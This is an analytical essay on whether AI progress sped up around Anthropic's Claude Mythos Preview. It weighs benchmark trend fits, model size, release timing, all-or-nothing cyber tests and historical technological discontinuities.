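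In an interview published on 29 November, the Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reports in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term broadly, to mean AI helping to build its successors. This doesn't necessarily contradict the October analysis, because the newer gains may have come after it, or AI may do a growing share of the work while the overall pace stays the same. Similarly, in computer chips, better design tools and 18 times the research effort produced only steady growth.

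OpenAI's figures also point to a gap between models' performance on benchmarks and in research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than benchmark extrapolations had predicted. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published comparable detail, so his finding doesn't refute METR's. But it is a reason not to assume that a doubling on well-specified tasks means a doubling in research ability.

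## Claude Mythos Preview and why steady progress can look like a jump

Many people outside Anthropic first noticed its faster progress in April 2026, when the company announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the model so good at attacking software that it gave access only to selected organisations, for finding and fixing flaws in their own software. The model's scores were well above the company's earlier trend. That makes Mythos a good test of the third link of the claim, that progress speeds up and looks abrupt from outside.

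### How far ahead of the trend Mythos was

Anthropic's best models gained about 15.7 points a year on AECI, the company's index of benchmark scores, up to Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on 5 February 2026. Mythos Preview followed two months later. In one fit, Anthropic allowed the trend line's slope to change at Opus 4.6. The line then rises by 67.4 points a year, 4.28 times as fast as before, so two months at the new rate equal about 8.6 months at the old one. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* takes its title from this fit.

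The scores on the chart show a smaller jump. Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos about 161, and a gain of eight points used to take about six months. The steep slope depends on very few models, so moving the bend changes it a lot. When Anthropic moved the bend back less than three months, to Opus 4.5, the ratio fell from 4.28 to 1.86.

In its report on the next model, Opus 4.7, Anthropic instead measured how far Mythos lay above a straight line through its earlier leading models. The gap was 5.8 points and the line rose by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos was about five months ahead of the trend. This is probably the most useful of these figures, because it doesn't require estimating a new slope from one or two models.

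Mythos stood out more in computer security. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known software flaw. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The evidence on finding new flaws is less clear. In 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In the software curl, which people and other AI tools had already checked very thoroughly, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

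METR's time horizon doesn't show how big the step was. Anthropic quotes METR's result for Mythos as "at least" 16 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The test had too few long tasks, with METR counting only 31 of the 228 as taking people eight hours or more. Even for the less capable Opus 4.5, METR (2026) estimated 4 hours 49 minutes with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

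Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. If time horizons double every 131 days, the rate Tadepalli used, a model released two months later should reach about 16.6 hours, so a true value of 16 hours for Mythos would mean no acceleration. But Mythos may have been well above that. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, predicted 16 hours from the model's other test scores. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, expected about 40 hours based on Anthropic's index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated 87 hours. All three estimates are compatible with "at least 16 hours."

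### A larger model, selective tests, AI help or luck

Mythos was probably much larger than the Opus models. Todd says it costs about five times as much to use, which suggests that it is about five times as large. Leaked information also placed it in a new tier above Opus. If size explains the jump, Anthropic got some of its future progress early, and it can't keep making its models five times larger every two months. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, guessed that training took about 10^27 calculations. That roughly matches the industry's long-term trend for a leading model in 2026, although it could still have been an unusually big increase for Anthropic.

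The strongest evidence for the size explanation is Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos. It scored about one point above the old trend line, well within the normal variation. If a sudden improvement in Anthropic's methods had caused the jump, it should have raised Opus 4.7's score too. dprkay points out that the two results are hard to reconcile without the size explanation, unless Anthropic used unusually little compute for Opus 4.7. But some new methods may have come too late for Opus 4.7, since a change to the main training run takes longer to reach users than a change to the later stages.

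Opus 4.7 is much weaker evidence of whether Mythos was speeding up research. Anthropic had probably used Mythos internally for a while before announcing it, but probably not long enough to affect a model released the following week.

AI assistance is unlikely to explain Mythos itself. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic shared some of the details with outside reviewers but not with the public. Todd's arithmetic supports Anthropic's account. Greenblatt estimated that Mythos made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Todd calculated that a 1.6-fold gain would speed up overall progress only about 1.2 times. The weaker models used to build Mythos would have contributed less.

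The choice of tests may have made the step look bigger. hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Anthropic's index uses hundreds of mostly internal tests, most of which were too easy for Mythos. With few hard tests left, its score is uncertain. Todd's best guess is that the index also gives more weight to programming and long tasks than Epoch AI's public version, which depends more on mathematics at the top end. Anthropic may have worked hardest on the skills its index measures.

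Whether progress looks like a jump also depends on whose trend one uses. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* describes Naam's attempt to convert Anthropic's scores to the public scale. Mythos broke the trend for Claude models, but relative to the whole industry it only moved Claude from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them. Greenblatt doubted that the conversion was meaningful, and at least one converted score doesn't match the model's public score. Still, a company that catches up with its competitors can accelerate sharply without the best available AI improving any faster.

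Mythos could also have been a fluke, since one model is weak evidence of a trend. That looks less likely for computer security, where Epoch AI later found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also jumped far above the earlier trend. Todd thought luck and an unusually large training run were the most plausible explanations. Opus 4.7's return to the trend favours the training run as the explanation, probably along with some advances by human researchers.

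### What outsiders and insiders could see

The scores of the unreleased models that METR saw keep rising too fast to fit a single step up at Mythos followed by a return to the old slope. Anthropic's public models alone do fit that pattern. Mowshowitz calls it a valid reading of the public data, though he was always sceptical of it.

But the internal models don't rule out a step. When dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fit the data quite well. Allowing ten weeks for Mythos to start affecting later models made the slope 1.69 times as steep. So a large training run could have caused the step while something else, perhaps the use of Mythos, sped up progress afterwards.

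Taken on their own, the Opus models' recent scores rise by nearly 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. If both rates held, Opus would soon overtake Mythos, so at least one of them can't last. dprkay suspects that the Opus models are catching up partly because Anthropic can now train them on Mythos's output. He allows that some of these patterns may be noise, since there are so few models and the error bars are so wide.

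Including unreleased models can even reverse the direction of a trend. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, and its successor Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Judging by those two released models, progress would seem to have stalled, but the unreleased Model 2, whose training The Indian Express dates to July 2026, scored 62.8%.

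NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes McCandlish as saying that outsiders struggle to judge the pace because most of the research happens inside the leading companies. But nostalgebraist notes that Anthropic's faster trend since late 2025 also appears in the public index, which includes no internal models.

### Release dates

Infrequent releases make steady progress look like a series of jumps. Suppose a laboratory's best internal model improves by 1.25 points every month. If the laboratory releases a model every two months, the public sees gains of 2.5 points. If it then waits six months, the next gain is 7.5 points. That gain looks dramatic next to the earlier ones, but it is on trend because the monthly rate is still 1.25 points.

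A shorter delay between training and release can put a model ahead of the trend. Suppose a laboratory usually releases its models six months after training ends, but releases one after only a month. That model appears five months early, about as early as Mythos was on Anthropic's index, even though the laboratory's research has not sped up.

A model's release date also depends partly on what counts as a release. Anthropic announced Mythos in April but did not make it generally available. Todd notes that if a full release would have taken another month, Anthropic made six months of progress in three months instead of two.

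An outsider can miss intermediate versions too, much as Lenski's team could not see the genetic changes that came before the cloudy flask. Epoch AI found that an early version of Mythos was very close to GPT-5.5 in computer security and that the version released in April was much better. Some of the dispute over whether Mythos was special arose because people compared different versions.

### Tests with only two outcomes

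A test that counts only complete successes can hide progress until a model is nearly good enough. The UK AI Security Institute has such a test, in which a model must take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that Mythos was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average.

The table shows how this can happen without a jump in ability. It assumes that every step has the same chance of success and that the first failure ends the attempt.

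| Chance of success at each step | Average number of steps completed | Attempts that complete all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3.4% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

When the success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, the average number of steps completed less than doubles, but attempts that complete every step become nearly six times as common. Ten attempts would probably produce no complete successes at 90% and about two at 95%. Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts, which would correspond to a rate of about 96% per step.

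The jump in complete successes is real if only complete successes matter. A hacker who gets through 31 of the 32 steps still hasn't taken over the network. Wiblin says in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that a straight line on a chart doesn't rule out a huge jump in practical impact. But the simulated network was small and poorly defended, and nobody was trying to stop the attack, so even the complete runs are weak evidence about real targets.

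All-or-nothing scoring doesn't fully explain Mythos's lead in security either. Epoch AI's index includes tests that give partial credit, and Mythos also made big gains on one that awards up to 16 points for getting closer to full control of a web browser's code. The UK AI Security Institute called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

### Expecting too little from compounding

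Steady exponential growth often surprises people because they expect each period to add about as much as the last. Suppose a model can do one-hour tasks in January and two-hour tasks in May. Someone who expects another hour every four months will predict four-hour tasks by the following January and seven-hour tasks a year later. If the length instead doubles every four months, the figures will be eight hours and 64 hours.

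Even people who expect exponential growth can guess too low if they extrapolate a total whose parts grow at different rates. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share rose. Suppose one company earns $90 million and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another earns $10 million and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue is $415 million after one year. Someone who expects the total to grow by the same percentage again will predict about $1.7 billion for the next year. It will be about $2.1 billion, even though each company is growing at the same rate as before.

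Progress may really have sped up, so being surprised doesn't prove that someone misunderstood compounding. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Both knew the exponential trends very well, so a misunderstanding of compounding is unlikely to explain their surprise.

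Experts also sometimes guess too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) describes having seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought the time horizon to eight hours by August. Progress was only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps. The time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024. After seeing predictions of a leap fail, forecasters had some reason to be cautious about the next year.

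Tests can also make people expect too much. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes new tasks that METR added in November because the old ones were too short. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Models did worse on tasks that needed judgement than on programming. When models had to design tests of AI ability, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

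### The step compared with past technologies

AI Impacts measured jumps in past technologies by how many years of progress at the earlier rate each one represented. By that measure, the Mythos step was small, at about five months on Anthropic's index and seven months in exploiting software flaws. The top of Epoch AI's interval is 13 months, while AI Impacts' smaller discontinuities start at ten years. The ten largest clear cases in its survey each represented more than a century of progress.

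This yardstick is very demanding in a field that moves as fast as AI. At a doubling every 131 days, a model ten years ahead of Opus 4.6 would have a time horizon of about 1.5 million years of full-time work, compared with 12 hours for Opus 4.6. No plausible improvement could be that large. Seven months is also about half the length of the trend that Epoch AI used for comparison. So Mythos was a large departure from a short and very steep trend, whereas nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of a slow one.

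The jump in nuclear weapons came from a new physical principle, but not every past jump did. AI Impacts found that many of the jumps in the size of ships and buildings happened mainly because somebody had the money and desire to build a bigger one with existing methods and materials. If Mythos was ahead mainly because Anthropic trained a much larger model, its lead is more like those jumps than the one in nuclear weapons.

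Famous inventions often turned out to be much smaller jumps than they seemed, or not jumps at all, because progress just before them was already fast. The Haber process, which turns nitrogen from the air into fertiliser, followed two other new processes within about a decade, one of them more than twice as good as the other. It was not a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition. Mythos also arrived during rapid progress, and its lead would be much larger if measured against the slower trend before 2024.

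The group's examples are a biased sample, since most were included because somebody suspected a jump, and the group says it has not rigorously checked the patterns it found. But one pattern, that progress often got faster after a major advance, is still relevant to what happened at Anthropic after April. From 1800 to 1945, the intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years. After the invention of the laser in 1960, it doubled about every six months for more than 15 years. The first lasers could be easily improved in many ways, and people made those improvements without any help from the lasers. A step followed by a steeper trend, as in dprkay's version of METR's chart, can therefore happen without a feedback loop.
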